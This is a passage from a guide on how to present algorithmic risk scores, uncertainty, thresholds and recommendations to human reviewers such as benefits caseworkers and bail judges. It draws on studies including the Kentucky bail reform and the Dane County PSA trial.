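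If mental images were the cause, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Communicating violence risk*, a survey of 226 clinical psychologists. Those who worked in forensic settings were less likely to release a patient when the description was vivid. It also matters whether the score gives the chance that a person will be violent or the chance that they won't. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) cite an experiment in which "26 percent likely to be violent" led to more decisions to commit a person than "74 percent likely to be nonviolent".

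These results show only that frequencies make a risk seem larger, though they are often used to recommend frequencies. Making a risk seem larger improves decisions only if the reviewer would otherwise underestimate it. It is also unclear which of the two groups of clinicians made better decisions. A designer who doesn't want to push the reviewer in either direction should at least show both how many cases out of the total have the outcome and how many do not.

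Ruback and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which is more useful to courts because its participants worked in them. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing wanted to know how to present a new risk score that ranged from 0 to 14. The 200 participants included 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 73 probation officers. Each read one-page summaries of six real cases, two each of burglary, theft and drug offences, and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested within three years of release. They then saw the offender's score and estimated the chance again.

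The display had six versions. Each showed the total score alone, the points for the factors that applied, or the points for all eight factors. Each also included either a bar graph or a table of the arrest rate at every score, with the offender's own rate highlighted.

The amount of detail made no measurable difference to the estimates. Estimates differed between the graph and the table only for the two burglaries, by about 3 percentage points and in opposite directions. Those averages also seem to include estimates people made before they saw the graph or table, so they are weak evidence that the format had any effect.

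The information itself had a modest effect. Participants changed 45% of their estimates, and the average estimate moved by 4.2 points across the six cases. The largest change was for a drug offender whose score had a highlighted arrest rate of 26%. The average estimate for that case dropped from 64% to 50%, still nearly double the highlighted rate. In all six cases, the final average remained above the highlighted rate, by about 11 points overall.

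The participants may have had good reasons, since they knew things about each offender that the score left out. Ruback and colleagues suggest that some saw the cases as exceptions, or discounted the score because they considered themselves experts. But reviewers who consistently think cases are worse than the statistics indicate should probably check whether they are right. A display could help by showing them, after a year, how often the people they rated at 50% were arrested.

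Only 21% of those invited to the experiment gave usable responses, and the sample may have been too small to detect modest effects of format. Every version gave the arrest rates as percentages, so the experiment didn't test how people would do with a label alone or with frequencies. Participants preferred the full list of factors and ranked the graph above the table, but these preferences had little relation to their estimates.

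Later work also gives little reason to expect much from format alone. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) examined how jurors respond to an expert's risk estimate. Adding examples of base rates or visual aids to a numerical estimate didn't change how risky the person seemed, and decisions on sentencing or release didn't differ between the versions. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a research summary for practitioners, still advises experts to use several formats so that jurors don't overestimate risk. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment gives it only limited support.

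*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested colours in an online experiment in which 104 people matched customers' emails to prepared replies. An AI system ranked eight replies for each email and marked each reply with either a traffic light or a decimal number. For two of the ten emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

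In one of these, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and got a yellow light, while the right one scored 0.24 and got a red light. Of the people who saw numbers, 51 of 53 chose the right reply, compared with 43 of 51 who saw colours. In the other, the replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. This time, 35 of the 53 people who saw numbers chose the right reply, compared with 45 of 51 who saw colours. The colours probably misled people when the cut-off exaggerated the difference between two replies, and helped when it made them look equal. If so, the designer's choice of cut-offs mattered more than the choice between colours and numbers.

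About half of these participants were students, and the emails differed in difficulty, so the result is only suggestive. Markus and colleagues also consider the evidence inconclusive on whether frequencies work better than probabilities. A designer should therefore first decide which facts the reviewer needs, and treat the format as less important.

### What the interval around 30% describes

The 30% rate comes from only 150 claims, and another 150 would probably give a slightly different rate. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty. If the office repeated the exercise with many samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the band's true rate. A simple formula gives:

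0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 150) = 0.30 ± 0.07

The interval therefore runs from about 23% to 37%. It describes the rate for the whole band, and this claimant's own chance may fall outside it, because claims within the band can differ by much more than that.

If the office had 15,000 claims in the band and 4,500 of them had an overpayment, the interval would shrink to 29.3–30.7%. The office would know the band's rate almost exactly, but the caseworker would be no better at telling which of the next ten claims have an overpayment.

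Some critics of risk tools want intervals for individuals. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* calculated 95% intervals for two popular tools for predicting violence. The intervals were wide for groups, and so much wider for individuals that the paper concluded individual estimates had hardly any value. Its warning against false precision is sound, but intervals for one person are hard to interpret. Applying a standard formula (Wilson's) to a group of one with a rate of 30% gives a range from about 2% to 90%, mostly because one case tells us very little about a rate. A single claim either has an overpayment or doesn't, so no one can observe a "rate" for it. Ruback and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about applying group rates to individuals.

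Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, use a more helpful distinction between *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the variability of outcomes. More examples won't reduce it, although better information about each case might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, and more examples can reduce it.

A caseworker could respond differently to two kinds of uncertainty in a score. If a claim has a 30% chance of an overpayment because similar claims turn out differently, she should look for details the system didn't have, such as a recent payslip. If the 30% is unreliable because the office has seen only a dozen claims from self-employed fishermen, she should give the number less weight. An interval covers only part of this second kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't allow for missing records, errors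 in the data or a change in the kind of people who claim.

### Check the rate for each group

A rate that is correct for a band as a whole can be wrong for groups within it. Suppose 100 of the 150 high-band claims come from men and 50 from women, and that 35 of the men's claims and 10 of the women's have an overpayment. The screen shows 30% for everyone, but the rate is 35% for men and 20% for women. A caseworker who relies on the screen will overestimate the women's risk by half.

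*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone within groups. It cites research finding that COMPAS placed too many women in its high-risk categories.

Small groups make the check difficult. With only 50 women and 100 men, the true gap between their rates could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. The office should collect more cases before drawing firm conclusions, but tell its caseworkers about the possible problem in the meantime. The best solution is usually for the vendor to recalibrate the system. Separate rates or cut-offs for men and women, such as those the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses, may be more accurate, but in many places they raise questions under discrimination law, which the office must settle before using them.

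### Flag an uncertain score or withhold it

Some systems treat uncertain predictions differently from the rest. Under *selective abstention*, the system withholds any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the reviewer decides without it. Under *selective friction*, the reviewer sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues compare these designs under UK law, using consumer credit and reoffending as their examples.

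They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If *p* is the predicted probability of an outcome, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the system is certain either way and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. If the system sets each claim's *p* to its band's rate, the entropy is 0.88 in the high band, 0.47 in the medium band and 0.24 in the low band.

A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag every high-band claim and no others. The flag would add no information beyond the 30%, because entropy depends only on the probability. Entropy can't show whether the 30% is based on 15,000 similar claims or on 15. Caseworkers might also learn to distrust high scores. Abstention would be even worse in this office, since the system would withhold its prediction for the claims most worth checking. A rare outcome always creates this problem, because the riskiest cases are the ones closest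 to 50%.

Abstention also raises a fairness problem. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little or poor data, so a lender would send more of their applications to manual review. Two applicants with similar finances could then face different procedures, and the one from the under-represented group might wait longer and depend more on which loan officer she got.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be *indirect discrimination* under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would need evidence that unaided staff make fewer errors on these applications, and it would have to consider gentler alternatives such as recalibration or flags. Sargeant and colleagues find selective friction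 easier to defend because everyone follows the same process and the reviewer keeps the prediction.

A flag can still do harm. If the system predicts that an applicant will repay but adds a yellow flag, a cautious lender may treat the flag as a reason to refuse the loan, and may do so more often for groups he already distrusts. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and others in which most lenders' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They also compare the flag with the written warnings that accompany COMPAS scores after *Loomis*, and doubt that those warnings make judges more sceptical.

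They argue for flags on legal grounds and say that nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions. In practice, a specific warning such as "The system has seen only 12 claims like this one" seems better than a yellow symbol, because the caseworker can see what is wrong and what she might do about it.

### Show a set of possible answers

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers instead of a single answer. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, measures how poorly the model rated the right answer in past cases with known answers, and uses the results to set a cut-off. For a new case, the list contains every answer the model rates well enough to pass the cut-off. With a target of 90%, the list will contain the right answer in about 90% of cases on average, provided new cases resemble the old ones. A long list indicates the model is unsure.

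Showing a set of likely answers can work well for questions with many possible answers, such as which of 20 conditions a patient has. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which such sets improved people's accuracy.

Sets of possible answers are less suitable for yes-or-no risks. In the 1,000 claims, a system that always answered "no overpayment" would meet the 90% target overall, but it would be right for only 70% of the high band and would miss every overpayment. If the designer required 90% within the high band as well, most of those claims would get the set "overpayment or no overpayment", which would give the caseworker no new information.

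Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue more generally that it is unclear how a guarantee about average coverage relates to a decision-maker's goals. A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members is most credible. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses would want to know if one is far more likely than the others.

### Treat stated confidence with care

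A screen may also show how "confident" the system is, but "confident" can mean several things. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compares "the AI is 90% confident" with "the AI was correct in 180 (90%) out of 200 cases". The version with counts is better because a reviewer can ask which 200 cases were used. But a figure for all cases can be badly wrong for one band, as with the invented model's 84% accuracy.

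Showing a confidence figure next to a risk score is particularly risky, because a busy caseworker who sees "overpayment risk 30%, confidence 90%" may remember the 90. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people used a quality score to help them judge an AI system's answers to questions about images. The researchers sometimes gave the score the wrong name or called it "AI confidence". People responded to the number and paid little attention to its name. The task was very different from decisions about benefits or bail, but designers shouldn't count on a small caption to stop people confusing two percentages.

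A language model summarising a claim might write that the claimant "probably" reported her new job in March. That "probably" is part of the generated text, and its error rate is unknown unless someone has checked a sample of such statements against the files. A deployer could collect 200 statements containing "probably" and count how many were true.

Hedged wording can still help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people had to accept or question an AI system's placements on a board. Messages that expressed doubt were among those that led to the best decisions, but people found the exchanges less smooth. When the messages were generic, people accepted almost everything. They also rated the AI that sent generic messages 4.08 out of 5 for understanding its partner, compared with 3.24 for the one that hedged. A buyer who chooses a summarising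 tool by user satisfaction might therefore pick the one that encourages the most over-reliance.

Where uncertainty is marked also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking it on single words or parts of words, on each relation the answer stated, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often overall but did not make them better at detecting errors, perhaps because the unmarked words seemed more reliable than they were. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Marks on relations or on the whole answer, but not on words, made people less confident in their own final answers.

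A caseworker who checks only the highlighted sentences in a summary of a case file will miss any error the model made with high confidence. She will also miss anything the summary left out, because missing text can't be highlighted.

### Do reviewers make good use of uncertainty?

Showing uncertainty doesn't reliably improve decisions. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people who saw an AI's recommendations along with its uncertainty did no better than people who saw only the recommendations. They also understood the AI no better.

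The title suggests that this is because someone who learns that the system is unsure still has to decide, and may be just as unsure herself. Schäfer and colleagues therefore gave another group guidance on what people and the AI system are each good at. With this guidance and the uncertainty display, people were more often right to rely on their own judgement, and overall results improved somewhat. Skill with numbers and familiarity with the format seemed to matter less than the difficulty and type of the case. An office should therefore pair a warning with advice on what to do, such as "the system can't read handwritten letters; check these yourself".

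Other experiments had different results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence level significantly improved people's performance, although one participant wasn't sure whether to trust it. That doubt is reasonable, because the confidence level can be wrong, just as the prediction can.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) ran a small test of forecasts with and without a display of uncertainty. Participants were less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty. Confidence had no significant relation to how well people did the task, so the drop in confidence doesn't show whether the display helped or hurt. A deployer should judge a display by how often reviewers follow right outputs and reject wrong ones. If nurses feel less sure but make the same number of mistakes, the display has probably only made their work less pleasant.

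### A minimum display

These results don't identify one best format. They do support a short display that includes the facts a reviewer would otherwise have to guess. For the claim in the high band, it might look like this:

| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Outcome and period | Overpayment within 12 months |
| Rate for similar claims | **30%**: of 150 claims in this band, 45 had an overpayment and 105 did not |
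| Rate for all claims | 10% |
| Uncertainty | The band's true rate is probably between 23% and 37%; this range is not about one claimant |
| Specific warning, if any | Few self-employed claimants in the data; check their income records yourself |

The 30% should be the largest figure on the screen. The counts show the reviewer both outcomes and how much evidence there is, whereas "30 of 100" could be based on 10 claims or 10,000. The counts should come from the office's own recent claims, because the rate behind a score can vary a lot from place to place.

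This part of the screen should leave out the raw score, the percentile and any general confidence figure. The office can keep them in its logs for auditors who may need them. If space is short, the office can remove the interval first and keep the base rate, because a caseworker who knows that the band's rate lies between 23% and 37% but not that the average is 10% can't tell whether the claim is unusual.

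The display still has weaknesses. A hurried reader could confuse its four percentages. The frequencies may also make the risk seem larger than the percentage alone would. And reviewers may ignore the rates, so the office has to test whether its own staff use them.

### Should the display use bands?

Bands have advantages. *The case against categorical risk estimates* concedes that judges and practitioners prefer categories, and that two of the most widely used forensic tools, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them. Bands also discourage reviewers from reading too much into a difference of one or two points, which another equally good model might have reversed, and they put enough cases in each group to measure a rate.

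As with the COMPAS bands, a wide band can give the wrong rate for a particular case. Suppose the high band starts at 70 points and its 45 overpayments are unevenly distributed. Of the 50 claims with 85 points or more, 22 (44%) have an overpayment, compared with 23 of the 100 claims with 70 to 84 points (23%). The claim with 74 points then has a chance of an overpayment nearer to 23% than to the 30% on the screen.

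The office could split the band, but the rates would become less certain. The interval would be about 15% to 31% for the lower part and 30% to 58% for the upper part. The split would clearly be worthwhile with several thousand claims, but it is a close decision with only 150. Still, a difference between 23% and 44% seems too large to hide from someone who may stop a payment.

Bands also create sharp jumps in the displayed rate. A claim with 69 points gets the medium band's 10% and a claim with 70 gets 30%, although the two may differ by a single late form. With enough data, the office could estimate a smooth curve and show the rate for each claim's score. Rounding that rate to the nearest 5% would keep most of the protection against false precision.

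An office with too little data for a curve should keep the bands but show each band's rate, such as "30%, compared with 10% for all claims", instead of a word like "high". The word would add only a suggestion that the caseworker should worry. If the law or the tool's manual requires a label, the rate should appear right beside it in larger type.

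## Decide whether to add a recommendation and when to show it

A caseworker who reads that 30% of similar claims had an overpayment still has to decide whether 30% is enough to act on. If the office adds a recommendation, such as "stop this payment", it has already made that decision for every claim with the same rate. It did so by choosing a *threshold*, the probability above which the system recommends action, and every threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

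### What a threshold assumes

Let *p* be the probability that a claim has an overpayment. Needless action, such as stopping a correct payment, costs *C*₁, and missing an overpayment costs *C*₂. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and the expected cost of leaving the claim alone is *p* × *C*₂. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If a miss counts four times as much as needless action, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the system flags the 30% claim. If a miss counts one and a half times as much, the threshold is 1/2.5, or 40%, and it doesn't. The model and the data are identical in both cases. For the 1,000 invented claims, the choice has these results:

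| A miss counts as much as | Threshold | Bands flagged | Claims flagged | Flagged needlessly | Overpayments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 needless actions | 40% | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 needless actions | 20% | High | 150 | 105 | 55 |
| 12 needless actions | 7.7% | High and medium | 500 | 420 | 20 |

The harm from a wrong recommendation depends on the action. A missed overpayment might be 12 times as bad as a needless phone call but only one and a half times as bad as a needless suspension. The office would then recommend a call for every claim in the high and medium bands but would not recommend suspending any claim.

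Different errors also harm different people. The office loses money when it misses an overpayment, while the claimant may lose her home over a needless suspension. In bail cases, needless severity harms the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who couldn't pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The formula holds only if action prevents the whole loss, which it often does not. If stopping a payment recovers only half of an overpayment, the benefit of acting is halved. With a ratio of four, the threshold then rises from 20% to 33%, and the 30% claim falls below it. An office that has never measured what its interventions achieve will probably set its thresholds too low.

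A transparent recommendation includes its threshold, who set it and why. The screen could show: "Phone the claimant. We recommend a call when more than 8% of similar claims had an overpayment, because we consider a missed overpayment about 12 times as bad as a needless call. The director of benefits set this threshold in March 2026." A caseworker who knows that this claimant is deaf, or that a call would frighten her, can then see which assumption doesn't fit.

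### Recommendations have an effect of their own

Deployers usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky already had a score when it added a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this sequence to measure the recommendation's own effect.

A court officer in Kentucky added up points for each defendant's record and circumstances. The officer could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged.

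About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend such release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The risk model could have been used with either cutoff, so the state's choice suggests that it wanted judges to be more lenient.

After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 50% relative to its earlier level in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright also looked at defendants near the cutoff, because someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got the recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 40% in this group. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this may have caused some of the increase. Albright estimated that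 judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the rest, that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail near the cutoff by 30–40%.

A simpler check is to look at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a tool to see that these people were low-risk, yet their chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

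Albright explains this in terms of blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright told McKay that once the law recommended leniency, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the threshold formula, the recommendation lowers *C*₂ as the judge experiences it. If she used to weigh a miss four times as heavily as needless severity and now weighs it twice as heavily, her personal threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

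A harsh recommendation should have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who ignores it is more exposed to criticism than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. A vendor's recommendation might carry less weight. Other evidence also shows that recommendations matter. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which officials sometimes calculated the recommended sentence wrongly. Judges clearly over-relied on these mistaken recommendations,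 which still affected the sentences they gave.

Even so, Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendation most of the time. According to slides by Albright, the law recommended lenient bail for 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants, while judges granted it to 46% and 36.7%. Following the recommendations would have produced a racial gap of 3.3 percentage points, but the judges' decisions produced a gap of 9.3 points. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the Kentucky reform had little or no effect on incarceration and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision, not the number of people in jail.

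### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA's scores and a recommendation together. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first randomised trial in a real court of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but released the printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond* (a signed promise to return to court).

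*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first hearings from the trial's interim data. The table below uses counts from an earlier version of the paper.

| The PSA recommended | Judge set cash bail, no printout | Judge set cash bail, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
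| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

When judges saw the printout, they set cash bail more often if the PSA recommended it and less often if it didn't. These changes almost cancelled out, so a court that monitored only its overall rate of cash bail would have concluded that the printout had no effect. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see the printout and in 24.5% when they could.

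Agreeing with the recommendation more often didn't make the decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because case numbers determined which cases got a printout, Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without one, and they found none. They also estimated that following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

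That result depends on how much weight each error gets, which Ben-Michael and colleagues' method makes explicit by assigning each error a loss. Imai and colleagues had already found that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a county gives enough weight to missed hearings and new crimes. As they describe it, the printout gave the judge a recommendation but did not state that weight.

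The trial's final report covered the full period. Its summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the PSA, so their arguments may have caused some of the shift.

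New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail itself may have prevented very little. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect recommendation about bail could have achieved little.

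One Dane County hearing shows how a recommendation can settle a doubtful case. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* reports that the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and chose the signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". That may be a sensible way to break a tie, but only if the official agrees with the threshold behind the recommendation.

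These modest effects seem typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research on criminal justice, concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Colours can act as recommendations

An office can also recommend something without meaning to. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From December 2021, the person leading the meeting could open a dashboard with a score from 1 to 20, a category from "very low" to "very high" and a colour from green to red. The county did not tie any category to an action, but a team could easily read red as "investigate".

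To find out whether teams did this, Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each of the four category boundaries, where the risk is nearly the same but the colour changes. They found no effect at most of the boundaries. Reports just above the boundary between orange and red were more likely to lead to an investigation, and to a formal one. Reports just above the boundary between "very low" and "low" were less likely to lead to an investigation, despite their higher risk. Since only one of these results is in the expected direction, chance could explain both. An office should still ask its caseworkers what they think red means.

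The study also estimated the effect of having access to the score, because a technical limitation meant that only morning meetings could display it. Access reduced investigations of low-risk reports without increasing them for high-risk ones, and the effect faded over time. This evidence is less reliable than it first appears, because the paper's abstract describes comparing mornings and afternoons before and after the launch, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps ruled this out. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, and the two handled somewhat different kinds of reports.

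### When a recommendation is worth adding

A recommendation makes sense if the deployer has a policy, as Kentucky's legislature did, that it wants reviewers to apply consistently and is willing to defend in public. If the managers of a benefits office can't agree on how bad a wrongful suspension is, they should show the rate and leave the recommendation out, since a threshold would only hide their disagreement from the caseworkers.

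The system should also have enough information to justify the action it recommends. The score that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, like the Douglas County tool, doesn't use the current report, so it supports "look again at the family's history" much better than "investigate" or "close". For the benefits score, "ask for the March payslip" would be a better recommendation than "stop the payment", because the caseworker learns something from the payslip whether or not the system was right.

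### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Showing the output first saves time and can direct the reviewer to the right part of the file, but it risks *anchoring*, which means starting from the first number one sees and adjusting too little from it. In theory, asking the reviewer for her own judgement first should prevent this.

The experiments give only limited support to that theory. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies* (2021), Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked members of the public to predict whether offenders would be arrested again, and found that they did not anchor on the tool's predictions. But the participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases, so the study is a poor guide to how a caseworker reviews a file. They also often predicted an arrest when they thought its probability was well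 below 50%, so people apparently apply their own thresholds even when nobody has mentioned the consequences of a wrong prediction.

Green and Chen compared several displays in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), again with members of the public, who made predictions about bail and loans. Some participants saw the risk assessment from the start, some found it already filled in as the default answer, and some made their own prediction before seeing it and could then revise theirs. Other versions added an explanation or feedback. The display affected what people did and sometimes improved their predictions. But with every display, including the one that asked for their own prediction first, people were poor at judging how accurate the tool was and didn't rely on it more when it performed better.

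Professionals who judge before seeing the output may become entrenched in their first view. The Douglas County teams reached a view before they opened the score, and the score changed only two decisions. In the Pennsylvania sentencing experiment, practitioners who had already made an estimate moved it by only about 4 points on average. Someone who has just told three colleagues that a report is harmless has a social reason to stick to her view. Neither these studies nor the Dane County trial randomly assigned some professionals to judge first and others to see the output first, so they can't show which order leads to better decisions.

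The time needed to record a first view is easier to estimate. The teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied have an hour for up to four reports. If recording a first view takes three minutes per report, four reports would use 12 minutes of the hour, almost the 15 minutes available for each report. A Kentucky judge who decides on bail in a few minutes would have even less time for this step.

A reviewer should probably form her own judgement before seeing the system's output when she has evidence that the system lacks, such as an interview or the text of the allegation. She could record her judgement privately in a few words, along with one fact that would change her mind, so that revising it later is not embarrassing. The output has to come first when the task is to sort a thousand claims and nobody could read them all.

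An office could also show the 30% score with the file and hold back the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. Albright found that the recommendation affected decisions beyond the effect of the score, which is a reason to try this, but the results don't show that the delay would help.

A third option is to show the output only on request. This saves reviewers time, and many will still ask for it. Kentucky's judges apparently did so in about 80% of cases when the risk level was optional. But the reviewers who would benefit most, those who are confident and wrong, have little reason to ask.

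Optional use also makes the system harder to evaluate. In Haim and Vaithianathan's data, teams investigated 46% of cases when they consulted the score and 39% when they didn't. The score may have made them more cautious, or they may have consulted it when they were already worried. Time of day also matters, because morning teams investigated more cases anyway.

### What it costs to disagree

Kentucky's judges could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". In Allegheny County, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a report with a mandatory flag. Both rules make agreeing easier than disagreeing, though Kentucky's only slightly.

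If a caseworker doubts six recommendations a day and has to spend ten minutes justifying each departure, disagreeing takes an hour of her day. She will probably first stop disagreeing in borderline cases, where her knowledge of the file might have made the difference. She may also worry that someone could use her written reasons against her if a case goes badly.

Some friction may still be justified if reviewers usually make decisions worse when they depart from the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, by contrast, the judges did better than the recommendation alone would have. A deployer can't know which situation it is in until it has compared its own reviewers' overrides with the outcomes. Even in the setting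 Angelova and colleagues studied, discouraging all overrides would have obstructed the one judge in ten who didn't do worse than the algorithm.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider a stronger rule, under which teams would investigate every report in the "high" and "very high" categories unless they gave reasons not to. They see a dilemma, because a score without such a rule may have no lasting effect. They also think that group discussion reduces the danger of automation bias in the county they studied. But under this rule, a team would have to justify closing a trivial report about a family with a long history, yet could close a report of a serious injury without giving reasons if the score was low. The score wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the report isn't used to calculate it.

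It would be better to require a written sentence for the harmful action than for disagreeing with the system. In the benefits office, the caseworker would write one whenever she stops a payment, whether or not the system recommended it. Accepting and rejecting a recommendation would take the same number of clicks. If some suspensions need a manager's approval, all suspensions of that size should need it. The manager should also review a sample of cases where the caseworker agreed with the system.

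The office should also promise in writing that rejecting a recommendation and giving reasons won't count against the caseworker, even if the claim turns out to be overpaid. Without that promise, following the recommendation remains the safest choice for her, however easy it is to reject.

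## Explain the output and give access to the evidence

A caseworker who is free to reject a recommendation still needs grounds for doing so. The 30% on her screen doesn't provide any, because every claim in the high band shows the same figure. An explanation should include details specific to the claim, such as which entries raised its score and which of those she could check.

The table applies six common kinds of explanation to the claim that scored 74.

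| Explanation and example | How it is produced | What the caseworker can infer | What she can't infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula: "Missing payslip, 24 points; recent change of job, 20 points" | The developer fits weights to past claims and rounds them | How any claim gets its score | Whether the weights suit an unusual claim |
| Factor contributions: "Missing payslip: 18 points above average" | Software varies or removes each entry and measures how the output changes | Which entries mattered most to this score | Whether those entries cause overpayments |
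| Similar past cases: "Three of the five most similar claims had an overpayment" | Software looks for past claims with similar entries | What happened in those five claims | How often it happens in such claims generally |
| Smallest change: "With the form on time, the band would be medium" | Software searches for the smallest change that alters the output | How close the claim is to a different result | Whether the change would alter the real risk |
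| Written rationale: "She changed jobs and has not documented her new income" | A language model generates the text | Which statements to check against the file | Why the system gave this score |
| Link to evidence: "Letter of 3 March, page 2" | Software retrieves a document from the file | Whether the document supports the statement | Whether the system missed another document |

### A small additive score

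Suppose the vendor's model is just a points table with five yes-or-no entries, four of which apply to this claim.

| Entry | Points if yes | This claim | Share of all claims | Compared with the average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March payslip missing | 24 | 24 | 25% | +18.0 |
| Changed job in the last six months | 20 | 20 | 30% | +14.0 |
| Second employer | 18 | 18 | 25% | +13.5 |
| Form arrived late | 12 | 12 | 40% | +7.2 |
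| Earlier overpayment | 26 | 0 | 20% | −5.2 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | | +47.5 |

The caseworker can redo this sum. If she finds the payslip in her in-tray, she knows the score should be 50, which is in the medium band. As with the PSA's points, she still needs the outcome rate.

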